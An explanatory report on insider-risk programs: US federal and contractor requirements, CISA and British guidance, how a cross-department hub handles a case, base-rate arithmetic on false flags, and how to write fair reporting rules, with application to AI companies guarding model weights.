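# Insider-Risk Programs and Reporting Culture in Organizations and AI Companies

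## Insider-risk programs: terms and origins

An insider-risk program is an organization's ongoing effort to prevent, detect and respond to harm from people it has trusted with access. It usually includes a small central team, some monitoring of computer use, staff training, and a way for colleagues and managers to report concerns about someone's behavior. US government texts call these insider threat programs. Federal agencies that handle classified information have been required to run one since the early 2010s, and companies with security clearances since 2016. Any other organization, including an AI developer with no classified work, can decide whether to have a program and what to include in it.

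Officials designed the US model to protect government secrets after a very large leak. Companies have since adopted it for other purposes, such as protecting trade secrets or preventing workplace violence, and some parts of it suit those purposes better than others.

### Insider, threat and risk

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises American operators of critical infrastructure on security. Its *Insider Threat Mitigation* defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. Resources include people and buildings as well as data and networks, so a repairer with a badge and a vendor with a login are both insiders. An insider threat is the potential for such a person to use that access or knowledge to harm the organization, on purpose or not. Insider risk is how likely that harm is and how much damage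 it would do. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020), the goal of a program is to reduce the risk to critical assets to an acceptable level. Removing the threat entirely would mean removing the access people need to do their jobs.

Because the definition is based on access and leaves out motive, it covers people who act for very different reasons. *Secure your team*, from New Zealand's domestic intelligence agency (NZSIS), sorts them along a spectrum of intent. A negligent insider knowingly breaks a rule without meaning harm, for example by emailing a sensitive file to a personal account to finish work at home. A coerced insider acts out of fear, perhaps because someone has threatened their family. A malicious insider sets out to do damage, for example by deliberately leaking sensitive material or by taking the job on behalf of a foreign state. People who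 act for a bribe and people tricked by an outsider fall between these types. The types can also mix, since cybercriminals often recruit insiders to work with them, according to CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*.

NZSIS says that unintentional acts are more common than deliberate ones, though it gives no figures. The distinction still matters for program design, because a notice that the company monitors its network may deter a would-be leaker but doesn't help an employee under threat, who needs a safe way to ask for help.

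### The critical path

Most programs rest on an idea about how a trusted employee comes to do harm. Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, reviewed known cases of espionage, sabotage and workplace violence and found the same four elements in roughly the same order. A person brings certain predispositions to the job, such as a drinking problem, a record of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group. The person then comes under stress, such as a death in the family, debt or a bad performance review, and begins to behave in ways that others notice, like picking arguments or ignoring security procedures. Finally, the organization responds badly, either by doing nothing or by acting in a clumsy and humiliating way. One of their examples is Chelsea Manning, the US soldier who gave a huge store of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010. The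 Army deployed her against psychological advice and despite a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her. After a violent episode and a demotion, it took away her weapon but not her access to classified information. The model gives programs a reason to step in early, because these steps take time and a good response can keep someone from going on to do harm.

The figures behind the model all describe people who went on to do harm. In one 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 80% of offenders had already come to their organization's attention for things like lateness, arguments or security violations. In a study of attacks on financial firms' systems, other people, most often coworkers, knew specifics of the plan in 31% of cases. These figures don't show how many employees argue or turn up late and never do anything worse, and Shaw and Sellers write that only a small minority of people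 with the predispositions ever act. The claim about the order of the steps relies on an unpublished manuscript, and they list that order among the hypotheses still to test. They also describe the ability to predict who will do harm as "not well established".

NZSIS, which uses an adapted version of the same model, makes the stronger claim that insider threats "never emerge without some kind of early warning". Shaw and Sellers would probably not go that far, since they warn that hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. If most people on the path never do harm, a program's early responses will mostly affect people who were never going to hurt anyone. That favors responses that an innocent employee would find tolerable, or even welcome.

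### From WikiLeaks to a federal standard

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on October 7, 2011, a year after most of the leaks. Route Fifty's *Obama issues 'WikiLeaks Order' to protect classified nets* (2011) made the connection in its headline. The order applies to federal agencies that operate or use classified computer networks. Each agency head must name a senior official to oversee how the agency shares and safeguards classified information, set up a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and report every year on the agency's compliance. The order also created a task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it one year to write minimum standards binding on the whole executive branch. The standards came out in November 2012 with a National Insider Threat Policy, according to ODNI's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF)*.

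Both texts are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), and their central requirement is to bring information together. A program must have access to counterintelligence and security files, including polygraph reports and travel records; network data, such as print logs; and personnel records, including payroll and disciplinary files. This is presumably because an odd trip abroad, a very large print job and a formal reprimand may each look unremarkable to the office that holds the record, and only someone who sees all three would think to ask about them.

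The other minimum standards are closer to ordinary corporate security. Agencies must monitor what users do on classified networks, and every employee with a clearance must sign an agreement accepting that the agency may use the results against them. Cleared employees must get awareness training within 30 days of starting work or gaining access, and again each year. They must also have a secure electronic way to report concerns to the program. Many agencies were still working toward the 2012 minimum when the task force drew up a maturity framework for stronger programs in 2017 and 2018.

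The federal rules on referring cases are relevant to what happened when other organizations borrowed the model. If a first review suggests a real threat, the policy has the program refer the matter to counterintelligence, security, information assurance, an inspector general or law enforcement. The list doesn't include counseling services or employee assistance programs. The standards allow for "other response actions", so an agency can offer help, but the emphasis is on investigation. This emphasis is in tension with the critical-path idea, which treats a heavy-handed response as one of the causes of harm.

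The other is a limit on the programs' reach. Section 7(e) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 13587* (2011) prohibits using these programs to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Section 7(i) weakens this limit by giving no one a right to enforce the order in court, so an employee who suffered retaliation would have to rely on the whistleblower laws themselves.

### Contractors with clearances

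The Defense Department then required companies that do classified work for the government to have a written insider threat plan, and to begin carrying it out, by November 30, 2016 (Daly, 2016). The requirement is now in a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, which took effect on February 24, 2021 and gave contractors up to six months to comply (Boston College, *Insider Threats Program*). *§ 117.7 Procedures* (eCFR) requires contractors to maintain a program to gather, integrate and report information that points to a potential or actual insider threat, in line with the 2011 order and the 2012 standards.

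The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees most of these companies, restated the requirements on May 20, 2026 in DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter ISL 2026-01* (2026):

- **A written plan.** The contractor sets down its procedures for deterring and detecting insider threats. DCSA's training center offers a sample.
- **A senior official.** This person must be an employee and a US citizen, hold a clearance at the facility's level and have the authority to run the program. In a small firm the facility's security officer can do both jobs.
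- **Gathering and reporting of indicators.** The program collects relevant information from across the company, and the contractor and its cleared employees must report anything that might affect a person's eligibility for access or suggest a threat.
- **Training.** Program staff take a specialized course once. Cleared employees take awareness training before they get access to classified information, and every year after that.
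- **An annual self-inspection.** The contractor's yearly review of its own security must cover the insider threat program, and DCSA assesses compliance as well.

The letter has no legal force of its own, and DCSA presents it as a clarification of existing duties. The binding duties come from the regulation, which requires the senior manager at each cleared facility to certify in writing every year that the self-inspection took place and that the company has corrected what it found. The regulation also makes cooperation with government security reviews a condition of staying eligible for classified work, and losing that eligibility is a serious sanction for a defense contractor. An inspector could check most of the list from paperwork, by confirming that a plan exists and that the right people hold the right certificates. A company can satisfy the whole list without knowing whether its program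 has ever prevented anything.

### Guidance for everyone else

The model reached companies with no such duty through advice, much of it from the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has collected insider cases for many years. Insider Threat Analyst's *Annotated Bibliography*, a practitioners' reading list, traces CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* back to 2005 and dates its seventh edition to 2022. CERT's guidance suits a business better than the federal texts do because it is framed around risk to critical assets, which a company can define as its source code, customer records, or an AI model's weights.

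CISA published its own guide in 2020 for governments at every level, non-governmental organizations and private firms. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* page describes it as adaptable to an organization's size and experience. Its four steps are to define the threat, detect and identify it, assess it, and manage it. Clearances play little part in the guide. It gives far more attention to violence, and to managing a troubled person over time, than the federal standards do, which mainly concern classified information.

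On September 9, 2026, CISA issued the first revision. It has new case studies and statistics, and Infosecurity Magazine lists added material on remote and hybrid work, access control, visitor screening and "adverse employee separations", CISA's term for what are mostly dismissals. (In January, CISA had published separate advice on assembling the team that runs a program, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* reported.) The pages on dismissals may be the most useful addition, because in research that Shaw and Sellers cite, dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance*, CISA recommends that managers coordinate with IT and security staff before a dismissal, cut off physical and remote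 access according to the risk, recover equipment and keep the former employee from returning without an escort.

Accounts differ on what the new AI material covers. Security Today reports warnings that insiders with privileged access could poison training data, alter a model's parameters or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI tools. It also describes warnings about outsiders who use deepfakes to fool staff. Infosecurity Magazine and SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) mention only people using AI to manipulate or deceive. Those two reports seem to follow CISA's announcement closely, while Security Today names specific acts, so it is probably closer to the guide's text. The difference matters to AI developers because employees who tamper with training data or model parameters are among the insiders they have most reason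 to fear.

SecureWorld also notes that the guide does not treat AI agents as a source of insider risk, although they now work inside many companies with their own logins and permissions. Several security executives told SecureWorld that this is the more urgent problem. Some of them work for firms that sell products to manage such accounts, so their view calls for some caution, but it is hard to dispute that an agent with broad access can expose data without any person intending it.

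British guidance comes from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government's technical authority on personnel security. Until May 2023 it defined an insider as someone who exploits their access, or intends to, for unauthorized purposes. It then dropped exploitation from the definition, partly because harm is often accidental and partly because the old wording did not distinguish the whole workforce from the few people in it who become dangerous. Its definition of an insider now nearly matches CISA's, but the two agencies still define "insider threat" differently. CISA uses the term for a possibility, while NPSA uses it for a person or group that intends to cause harm or is likely to. American readers of British guidance can easily miss that a British manager who calls someone an insider threat is making a judgment about that individual. In early 2026 NPSA set out five principles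 for managing insider risk, which WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) UK National Protective Security Authority* (2026) summarizes. They include the spectrum of intent and the critical pathway, and New Zealand's version follows them closely. All of this is advice to organizations and creates no legal duty.

### Which rules bind an AI company

An AI company with no classified contracts falls outside every binding text above. The 2011 order and the 2012 standards do not apply to it because it is not a federal agency. It is also not a contractor under Part 117. The eCFR's *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions* defines a contractor as an entity that one of five federal agencies has found eligible for access to classified information. The company may voluntarily follow guidance from CISA, CERT or NPSA, but no agency will inspect the resulting program under these rules, and no executive has to certify it.

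Under a classified contract, the program that Part 117 requires has to cover only cleared personnel, because the regulation defines an insider as *cleared* contractor personnel with authorized access. If an AI company clears fifty people to work on a defense project, the program has to cover those fifty. Covering an engineer without a clearance who can copy the weights of the company's best model is voluntary. The company could therefore pass its government reviews and still have no program for the people who could do it the most damage.

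The whistleblower clause in the 2011 order applies only to the programs that the order set up. A company that borrows the federal model can adopt its monitoring and pooled personnel files without that clause. Its employees' protection then depends on other laws and on whatever the company has promised them.

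## The central team and how it handles a case

Somebody in an insider-risk program has to receive reports and alerts, work out what they mean and see that the right person acts. Most guidance gives this job to a small team, often called a hub, drawn from several departments, because one department rarely knows enough on its own. The federal rule on pooling records exists for the same reason.

### Who sits in the hub

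CISA's revised guide of September 2026 recommends a group with members from physical security, human resources, IT, legal and privacy, according to Security Today. The agency's January guidance suggests including insider threat analysts, HR, lawyers, information security, physical security and operations from inside the organization, according to the law firm Covington. Outside members may include police, investigators, risk-screening firms and medical or mental health professionals.

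Federal agencies include more offices. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) advises them to involve every office that receives and keeps information about employees' background and conduct as part of its work, such as counterintelligence and the inspector general. It also recommends including lawyers, civil liberties and privacy officers, and the officials who protect whistleblowers.

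In a company, the main members would contribute roughly the following:

| Member | What they bring to a case |
|---|---|
| Physical security | Badge and visitor records, and experience with threats and violence |
| IT security | Logs of downloads, logins and devices, and the ability to cut off access |
| Human resources | Job changes, leave, disputes and resignation dates, and knowledge of how the company treated similar cases |
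| Legal | What the company may collect, and what it may do to an employee |
| Privacy | Whether the hub needs a piece of data at all, who should see it and when to delete it |
| Behavioral expert | Whether someone's conduct points to distress, a grievance or danger |

Few companies employ a psychologist who can assess threats, and CISA's January list includes mental health professionals among the team's outside members. A company that follows the list should have one under contract before a case arises. Otherwise, an IT analyst and a lawyer may have to judge whether a colleague is dangerous.

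CISA advises teams to have clear leadership and meet routinely, but the published summaries of its guidance don't specify which executive should be in charge. In federal agencies, a senior official leads the effort and keeps the agency head informed. A working group drafts the policy and an implementation plan, which the agency head approves. The group then sets up a program office with its own manager and staff, hands over most of its duties and meets less often. A company could copy this on a smaller scale by having a full-time program manager chair the hub and run its cases, while department heads meet a few times a year to settle policy.

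Deciding who the program manager should report to is harder. The chief information security officer is the obvious candidate because much of the data comes from that office, but the hub may then treat every case as a technical one. The general counsel knows the legal limits better and has less stake in whether the monitoring tools look useful. Either could work if the program manager can also go directly to a committee of the board.

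### CISA's four phases

In January, CISA published *Assembling a Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Team*, an infographic with guidance for operators of critical infrastructure and for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. It divides the work into four phases: plan, organize, execute and maintain.

In the planning phase, the organization decides what the team is for, which assets matter most, how much risk it will accept and how reports will reach the team. A drug company might decide that the team should cover its trial data but not its sales forecasts. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks* reports that CISA wants organizations to settle the team's priorities, members and procedures before an incident.

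In Covington's account, the organizing phase is largely about the team's relations with the rest of the organization. The team guides awareness training, encourages employees to report concerns and supports departments that notice possible trouble. CISA wants trusted staff with varied expertise because they will be better at interpreting data from different parts of the organization.

Execution is the daily running of the program. *CISA Issues New Guidance to Address Insider Threats* (Edwards, 2026) lists mandatory training, coordinated analysis and response, and a hub to gather, review and analyze information. CISA uses "hub" for one function of the team, though in a small company the same few people would perform every function. CISA also encourages teams to consult lawyers, since the teams handle private information and must comply with privacy, employment and record-keeping laws.

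In the maintenance phase, the team keeps training, revises its procedures, asks employees for feedback and extends the program to new lines of business. The last step is easy to forget, but if a software company opens a hardware lab and nobody tells the team, it won't know which of the lab's designs are sensitive or who can copy them.

CISA calls these teams "essential" in an announcement reprinted in HSToday's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Organizations to Take Action Against Insider Threats* (2026), but gives no figures for how much harm they prevent. The benefits it lists, such as a broader view of risk factors and faster recognition of patterns, are plausible. The broader view follows almost automatically from involving more departments.

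The published summaries cover building a team in some detail, but they don't explain who may open an inquiry, who may read the file or when a case has to close. A company has to write those rules itself. *Building an Effective Insider Risk Management Program* (Trzeciak, 2021) lists the documents that most organizations need: a policy, a charter, a concept of operations, an implementation plan, an incident response plan and a communications plan. The rules for handling a case would mostly go in the concept of operations, which describes how the team works. Trzeciak, who directed CERT's insider threat center, advises companies to involve lawyers and privacy officers before anyone drafts these documents, and to keep them involved in investigations and in deciding how inquiries end.

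### A company example: Trellix

Trellix, a cybersecurity company, introduced the first version of its *Insider Risk Policy* (2026) in April of that year. It has published only the title page and table of contents, but these give some idea of what a private program looks like. The policy belongs to Federal Security Services, a group in the office of the chief information security officer. The sections on the Insider Threat Working Group and on response and remediation are each about a page long. The warning signs take up about four pages and cover job performance, security violations, technical activity, money problems, drugs and alcohol, personal conduct and crime.

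Several of those headings, including "financial considerations" and "personal conduct", also appear in the US government's criteria for granting security clearances. People with clearances expect their employer to take an interest in their debts, but a software engineer who has never held a clearance may be surprised. The page counts are only a rough guide to priorities, and Trellix may have separate procedures for handling cases. But a company that copied this outline would have a long list of reasons to suspect someone and much less guidance on what to do next.

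### How much a flag tells the hub

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, and five of them are on course to do serious harm. The company screens everyone using monitoring and reports from colleagues. The screening catches 80% of the five and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

It therefore flags four of the five, and about 100 of the other 4,995. The share of flagged people who are real cases is:

(0.80 × 5) / (0.80 × 5 + 0.02 × 4,995) = 4 / 103.9 ≈ 3.8%

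Because real cases are so rare, about 25 of every 26 people referred to the hub are innocent, even though the screen clears 98% of innocent staff. Catching all five real cases would raise the share of referred people who are real cases only to 4.8%. Reducing false flags helps much more, but even a tenfold cut, to 0.2% of innocent staff, would leave about ten innocent people flagged alongside the four real cases. These figures are invented, and a real company is unlikely to know its own. But serious insider harm is rare almost everywhere, so most real screens probably have the same problem.

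A flagged employee is still about 38 times as likely as the average employee to be one of the five, so the hub shouldn't ignore the referral. It should start with steps it would be willing to take with 25 innocent people in order to find one who isn't, such as checking whether the person's work explains a download. Suspending everyone who is flagged would mean suspending about a hundred innocent people, and on the critical-path view, a humiliating response can itself push a troubled employee toward doing harm.

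A referral also shouldn't affect anyone's pay or promotion. If the company ran the same screen every year and its mistakes fell at random, the screen would wrongly flag nearly one in ten employees at least once within five years.

The arithmetic also helps explain why a hub should combine information. Suppose it put the 104 flagged people through a second, independent check that was just as accurate as the first. That check would flag about three of the four real cases and only two of the hundred innocent people, so roughly 62% of those flagged twice would be real. But the company would miss nearly two of the five real cases, and signals in a real workplace are seldom independent. A hard deadline, for example, may lead an innocent engineer both to snap at colleagues and to move a lot of files.

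### One case from start to finish

In the following invented case, a program manager chairs the hub, which also has an analyst, members from HR, IT security, legal and privacy, and a psychologist on contract.

#### Intake

A coworker reports on the company's form that an engineer has become short-tempered, stopped joining the team for lunch and told her he was "done with this place". Nine days later, monitoring software flags the same engineer for copying 60 gigabytes of source code to a company-issued external drive.

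The analyst logs the coworker's report when it comes in, separating what the coworker saw and heard from what she concluded. When the alert arrives, the analyst searches the hub's records for the engineer's name and links the alert to the report. Without a hub, the report might have stayed with HR and the alert with IT.

The analyst decides only whether the matter belongs with the hub. A harassment complaint would go to HR. A report that the engineer had been talking to a regulator would go to the legal department, because the hub should not investigate that. For now, only the analyst and the program manager can see both items, and nobody else can see the coworker's name.

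#### Triage

The program manager decides the same day how urgent the case is. If the coworker had reported a threat of violence or suicide, the manager would immediately call physical security and the psychologist, and the police or an ambulance if necessary. There is no sign of such a threat here, and the engineer had permission to use the code he copied.

The program manager opens a preliminary inquiry and asks IT security to preserve the logs, which doesn't harm the engineer. He keeps his access. IT security knows about the inquiry into the download but can't see the coworker's report, and the engineer's manager doesn't know about the inquiry yet.

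#### Gathering context

The lawyer and the privacy officer decide what the hub may look at and write the decision down before anyone looks. The rules vary by country, and in some places the company may have to consult employee representatives first.

They approve four questions. Was the copying part of the engineer's assigned work? Did he copy anything from projects he doesn't work on? Has he given notice? Has he had a recent dispute with the company? They turn down the analyst's request to read his chat messages, and they rule out medical and counseling records completely.

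Each department answers its question without handing over the whole file. HR replies that the engineer hasn't resigned, but that his manager refused him leave five weeks ago. IT security finds a work order assigning him to move code to a new system. The order covers everything he copied except one folder, which belongs to another team.

The resignation question is probably the most useful of the four. In Trzeciak's summary of insider incidents, people who stole intellectual property were typically current technical or sales staff who acted within 30 days of resigning. They did it at work, during normal hours, with authorized access. Saboteurs were typically former employees who connected remotely outside working hours. A download at three in the afternoon therefore does little to clear the engineer, although the lack of a resignation counts somewhat in his favor. However, like the figures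 behind the critical path, this summary describes only people who did harm.

#### Assessment

The members meet to discuss a two-page summary that leaves out the coworker's name. The psychologist joins by phone and hears about the behavior without learning who the engineer is. The program manager, who chairs the meeting, gives a view last so that the others don't simply agree with it.

They write down the most likely innocent explanation, that he copied the extra folder by accident, and the possibility that he is taking another team's work. They then look for ways to tell the two apart, the simplest of which is to ask him about the folder. The group thinks that theft is unlikely but that he may be having a hard time. If the members disagreed, the program manager would decide and record the objections.

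#### Response

The hub recommends what to do, and the people who normally have authority decide. The manager and HR decide about leave and duties, and the head of IT security decides about access. The manager now learns about the extra folder, but not that a coworker filed a report.

The manager asks the engineer about it, as he would ask anyone on the team. The engineer explains that he used a script that copies the whole directory. IT security confirms this, and the engineer deletes the folder. The manager also reconsiders the leave request and mentions the company's counseling service.

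If the engineer had accepted a job with a competitor and moved the folder to a personal drive, the lawyer would have taken over the inquiry and the head of IT security would have cut off his access. The general counsel would then have decided whether to call the police.

#### Documentation

The analyst has kept a record throughout and now completes the file. The file includes what each person reported, what the hub looked at and who approved it, the explanations the hub considered, and the reasons for its decision. The system also logs everyone who opens the file.

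The program manager decides who can see the file, in this case the analyst, the lawyer and the privacy officer. The file stays out of the engineer's personnel record, so nobody who considers him for promotion will see it. According to Covington, CISA wants teams to store such records securely and share them only with people who need them. The analyst should also assume when writing the file that the engineer may read it, since some privacy laws would let him ask for a copy.

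#### Review

The program manager sets a review for 30 days later. The analyst checks that the large downloads ended when the engineer finished moving the code, and asks HR whether he got his leave. HR answers yes or no without giving the reason for the leave. The hub does no extra monitoring of the engineer in the meantime. The lawyer would have to approve a plan for any such monitoring and set an end date.

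#### Closure

The program manager proposes closing the case, and the privacy officer has to agree. They record the outcome as "explained" and set a date for deleting the file. The analyst thanks the coworker and tells her that the hub looked into her concern, but not what it found. IT also changes the script so that it copies only the folders an engineer asks for. Trzeciak says insider programs are good at finding broken business processes like this one.

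### Where hubs fail

The case would have gone worse if HR had refused to answer. The hub would have known about a download and an angry remark, but not about the refused leave. Federal standards require agency offices to share records with the program, while a company's hub gets only what department heads agree to give it. They are right to refuse some requests, especially for counseling records. Departments should settle in advance which questions they will answer, so they don't argue about it during a case. Trzeciak recommends formal channels for sharing information, along with limits on what the team may disclose.

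A hub can also have members from six departments and still approach cases the way only one of them would. According to Trzeciak, programs have succeeded at connecting scattered information and at detecting blatant policy violations by technical means, but they struggle with "proactive responses to the conditions that precede harmful acts". He gives no data for this. Still, one would expect it when IT security pays for the hub and supplies most of its staff, because an analyst who spends all day with download logs may not think to ask whether an employee was refused leave.

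Executives are difficult for any hub because they often have wider access than engineers and can fire the program manager. A hub that reports to the chief information security officer can't easily investigate that officer. Federal agencies have inspectors general for such cases, and the National Insider Threat Task Force wants them in the working group. A company can adopt a rule that any referral about a senior executive or a hub member goes to a board committee, which can hire outside investigators. It needs to adopt the rule before the first such referral, because an executive already under suspicion will have a strong reason to oppose it.

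Poor records cause trouble more slowly. Security Today reports that insider incidents take an average of 81 days to contain, according to research cited by CISA, and people forget details or change jobs in that time. A hub that doesn't record how its cases end also can't calculate its own version of the 3.8%. Its members will probably remember the few real cases better than the hundred false ones and come to trust the screen more than they should.

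Finally, the hub itself needs oversight, because its members are insiders who can see information about employees that no single department holds. The task force independently assesses federal programs, but a company with no classified work has no such assessor unless it appoints one. Its internal auditors or an outside firm could review a sample of closed cases each year to check that someone approved every search, that the hub treated similar conduct alike, and that it deleted files on time.

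They should also look for cases that began with a complaint about the company. A hub is well equipped to find out which employee spoke to a reporter or a regulator, and an executive may eventually ask it to. The task force's advice to include whistleblower-protection officials is a partial safeguard against this. CISA's member lists, as reported by Covington and Security Today, include no such official. A company that follows CISA would have to add one and give that person the power to stop an inquiry.

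## How a behavioral concern is reported

An employee who sees a colleague do something worrying must decide whether to report it, whom to tell and whether to give their own name. The organization settles much of this in advance when it writes the reporting rule, sets up the form and phone line, and chooses who reads the reports. If the rule is too loose, the hub receives gossip about people who have done nothing wrong, but tightening it too far cuts off the early signs that the critical-path model relies on.

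### What counts as reportable

A useful report starts with something a person saw or heard, such as an engineer copying another team's folder. The hub can check that, but not a claim that he "seems disloyal". Nationality, religion, political opinion and diagnoses aren't conduct, and coworkers are in no position to diagnose each other.

CISA's *Insider Threat Reporting Template* (2024) is a short form that any organization can adapt. It asks for a description of the incident, the place, date and time, the type of concern, and the person's name, job title and role. According to a note at the bottom, employees should report only when they have "articulable facts to support a rational conclusion" that the behavior is suspicious or suggests a crime. The phrase resembles the test American courts apply to police stops, and it means roughly that the reporter can state what happened and why it would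 worry a reasonable person. The note also rules out reports based only on constitutionally protected activity, traits such as race, religion or disability, or any combination of these.

The form is less clear about early signs of trouble. Its examples of concerns include substance abuse, "financial considerations" and "behavioral considerations", so an employee who follows the list would report a colleague who has started drinking after a divorce. An employee who follows the note would not, because the colleague isn't suspicious in the note's sense.

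Britain's NPSA sets a much lower threshold for reporting. The video in its staff education campaign, *It's OK to Say*, asks whether a colleague has seemed more anxious than usual, worked late unexpectedly or made sudden trips abroad, and tells viewers to trust their instincts. According to Mark Rowe's summary of the campaign's guidance in the trade magazine Professional Security, the reason is that a list of behaviors helps staff know what to look for, but they may hesitate to mention anything that isn't on it.

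Relying on instinct also lets in prejudice, since an employee with family overseas will make more sudden trips than one without. A low threshold for reporting also produces more false flags, which already outnumber real cases in almost any screen. NPSA partly allows for this by telling staff that the behavior may mean nothing or may reflect a welfare need. A low threshold is much easier to defend if the usual first response is a friendly conversation rather than an investigation.

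### The duty on people with clearances

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3, 2017) requires Americans with access to classified information, or in other sensitive government positions, to report one another for certain behavior. The list covers unwillingness to follow rules, unexplained wealth or excessive debt, alcohol abuse, illegal drug use, crime, and misuse of government property or systems. Someone who fails to comply can lose their own clearance. Shortly before the directive began applying to contractors in August 2021, the trade site ClearanceJobs (2021) called the requirement to report others the "nark rule".

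Covered people must also report a colleague's "apparent or suspected mental health issues", but only where there is reason to believe that these may affect the colleague's ability to protect classified information. That condition ties the report to the job, although the rule still asks a coworker to guess at an illness. A catch-all item covers "any activity that raises doubts" about whether a colleague's eligibility is clearly consistent with national security. Coworkers must therefore apply the same standard that trained officials use to decide on clearances, but without the full file those officials have.

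An appendix to SEAD 3 lists the facts that a report must contain. A report about a foreign bank account must name the institution and the country, and one about a live-in partner must include five items, including place of birth. The appendix has no entry for a colleague who resists security rules or "raises doubts", so it doesn't help people decide what to include in the reports that require the most judgment.

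The Defense Department had heard complaints that an earlier reporting rule was too vague. For *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) interviewed 45 security and other managers at 20 federal agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and staff, who found the requirement "too broad and amorphous". Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended a short list of serious behaviors, with examples, that ordinary employees would review before its release. The department's personnel security research center later wrote such a list. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Personnel Security* page describes the listed behaviors as requiring "little or no speculation".

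The case of Jerry Whitworth, a Navy spy, shows why it helps for reporting rules to name specific acts. His coworkers saw classified papers in his personal locker and knew he took such material home, but they assumed he was only keeping up with his work. If a rule had required them to report anyone who took classified material home, they wouldn't have had to judge his reasons.

A Defense Department directive does name such acts. Its tables, reproduced in blog.cyberwar.nl's *U.S. DoD Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)*, include storing classified material at home and copying it without authorization. The department can punish people for not reporting those acts, but not solely for failing to report a colleague's unexplained wealth or odd foreign trips. This division is imperfect, since people can also be punished for not reporting "unwarranted work outside of normal duty hours",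 which a coworker can seldom judge. Still, a company could usefully adopt a similar system, requiring staff to report a few acts and allowing them to report a wider range.

SEAD 3 also requires people to report on themselves. At the Secret level, they must disclose arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, and treatment for alcohol or drugs. At the Top Secret level, they must also disclose marriages and windfalls of $10,000 or more. Self-reporting gets the facts from the person who knows them best, but having to name the treatment provider, as the appendix requires, may deter some people from getting treatment. An ordinary company has little need for most of these disclosures, but it does need employees to report when an outsider tries to bribe, blackmail or trick them into giving up information. SEAD 3 covers such attempts too.

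### A bad rule and a better one

Suppose an AI company wants its staff to speak up when a colleague may be stealing model weights. It might write this:

> Employees must immediately report any colleague who seems disgruntled, secretive or disloyal, has unusual foreign ties, or otherwise gives cause for concern. Failure to report may result in dismissal.

Or it might write this:

> You must report it if you see someone copy model weights to a personal device or account or use another person's login to reach them, or if someone asks you to help get around an access control. Please also report anything else you see that puts the weights at risk. Tell us what you saw or heard, when and where. You don't need to know why the person did it. Don't report anyone because of their nationality, religion, politics or health, or because they have criticized the company or complained to a regulator. You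 won't be in trouble for an honest mistake.

The first rule would lead employees to report a researcher who phones her parents in Shanghai and another who argued against a product launch, but it would miss a thief who seems happy at work. The threat of dismissal makes the over-reporting worse, because anxious employees are safest reporting everyone. The second rule would miss some early signs of distress, so the company needs another place for employees to report those.

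### Where reports go

CDSE, a US government training center, tells staff to report concerns to a supervisor, a security officer or the insider threat program. NPSA lists more options, including a hotline, a confidential mailbox, a security guard and, where it is safe, the colleague themselves. Managers who hear a concern can take it to security, HR, or the welfare or vetting team.

A manager often knows the context, such as a deadline that explains someone's late nights, but is no use when the concern is about that manager. HR will know about a dispute or refused leave. Security can act fastest if someone is taking files. A hotline suits someone who wants to talk the concern through, while a web form is open at any hour and can prompt for the date and place. NPSA advises organizations to accept confidential reports about anyone with access, including managers, contractors and visitors.

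Organizations now receive more reports through web forms than by phone. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) found this in 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025, and Safecall (2026) puts the web's share at 71%. Both companies sell reporting services, and their data cover every kind of workplace complaint. Insider concerns are probably a small part of those data.

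Employees can report a concern through several routes, as long as all reports reach one place. CISA's *Insider Threat Reporting Templates* (2024), a guide to its forms, describes a "submit" button that generates an email to an address the organization chooses, so that reports collect centrally. The form has no field for the reporter's name, but employees may not notice that an email from a work account includes it anyway. A company that promises anonymity therefore needs a different tool.

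### Anonymous, confidential and named reports

| Report | Who knows the reporter's identity | What the hub can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Nobody | Check logs and records, and compare the report with others. It can ask questions only if the system allows replies. |
| Confidential | The few people who handle reports | Call the reporter, find out what they saw themselves and judge how reliable they are. It must keep the name out of any conversation with the colleague. |
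| Named | Whoever needs to know, possibly including the colleague | Take a statement and use it in a disciplinary hearing. |

When a report is anonymous, the hub may be unable to fill in even a missing date. INWO, the ombudsman for whistleblowing in Scotland's health service, warns in its *FAQs* that anonymous reporters also get no feedback and no protection under its standards. Technology has removed some of these drawbacks. London's National Theatre lets anonymous reporters switch on two-way messaging and promises them a reply within two working days. It also compares anonymous reports to find patterns, which can be useful even when each report has too little detail to act on.

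Confidentiality has limits too. Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council tells staff that it may be unable to deal with some matters unless they are prepared to be a witness. A hub can often avoid needing a witness by finding the same fact in its own records, such as a download log that confirms what a coworker saw. Even without a name, a report may identify the reporter if only one person was in the room. Article 16 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which protects people who report breaches of EU law, therefore lets only authorized staff see the reporter's name or any information that would reveal it, unless the reporter explicitly agrees to wider disclosure.

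Confidential reporting is probably the best default for most behavioral concerns, because the hub can ask the reporter questions and the colleague being reported doesn't learn who spoke. An anonymous route should stay open for people who would otherwise say nothing.

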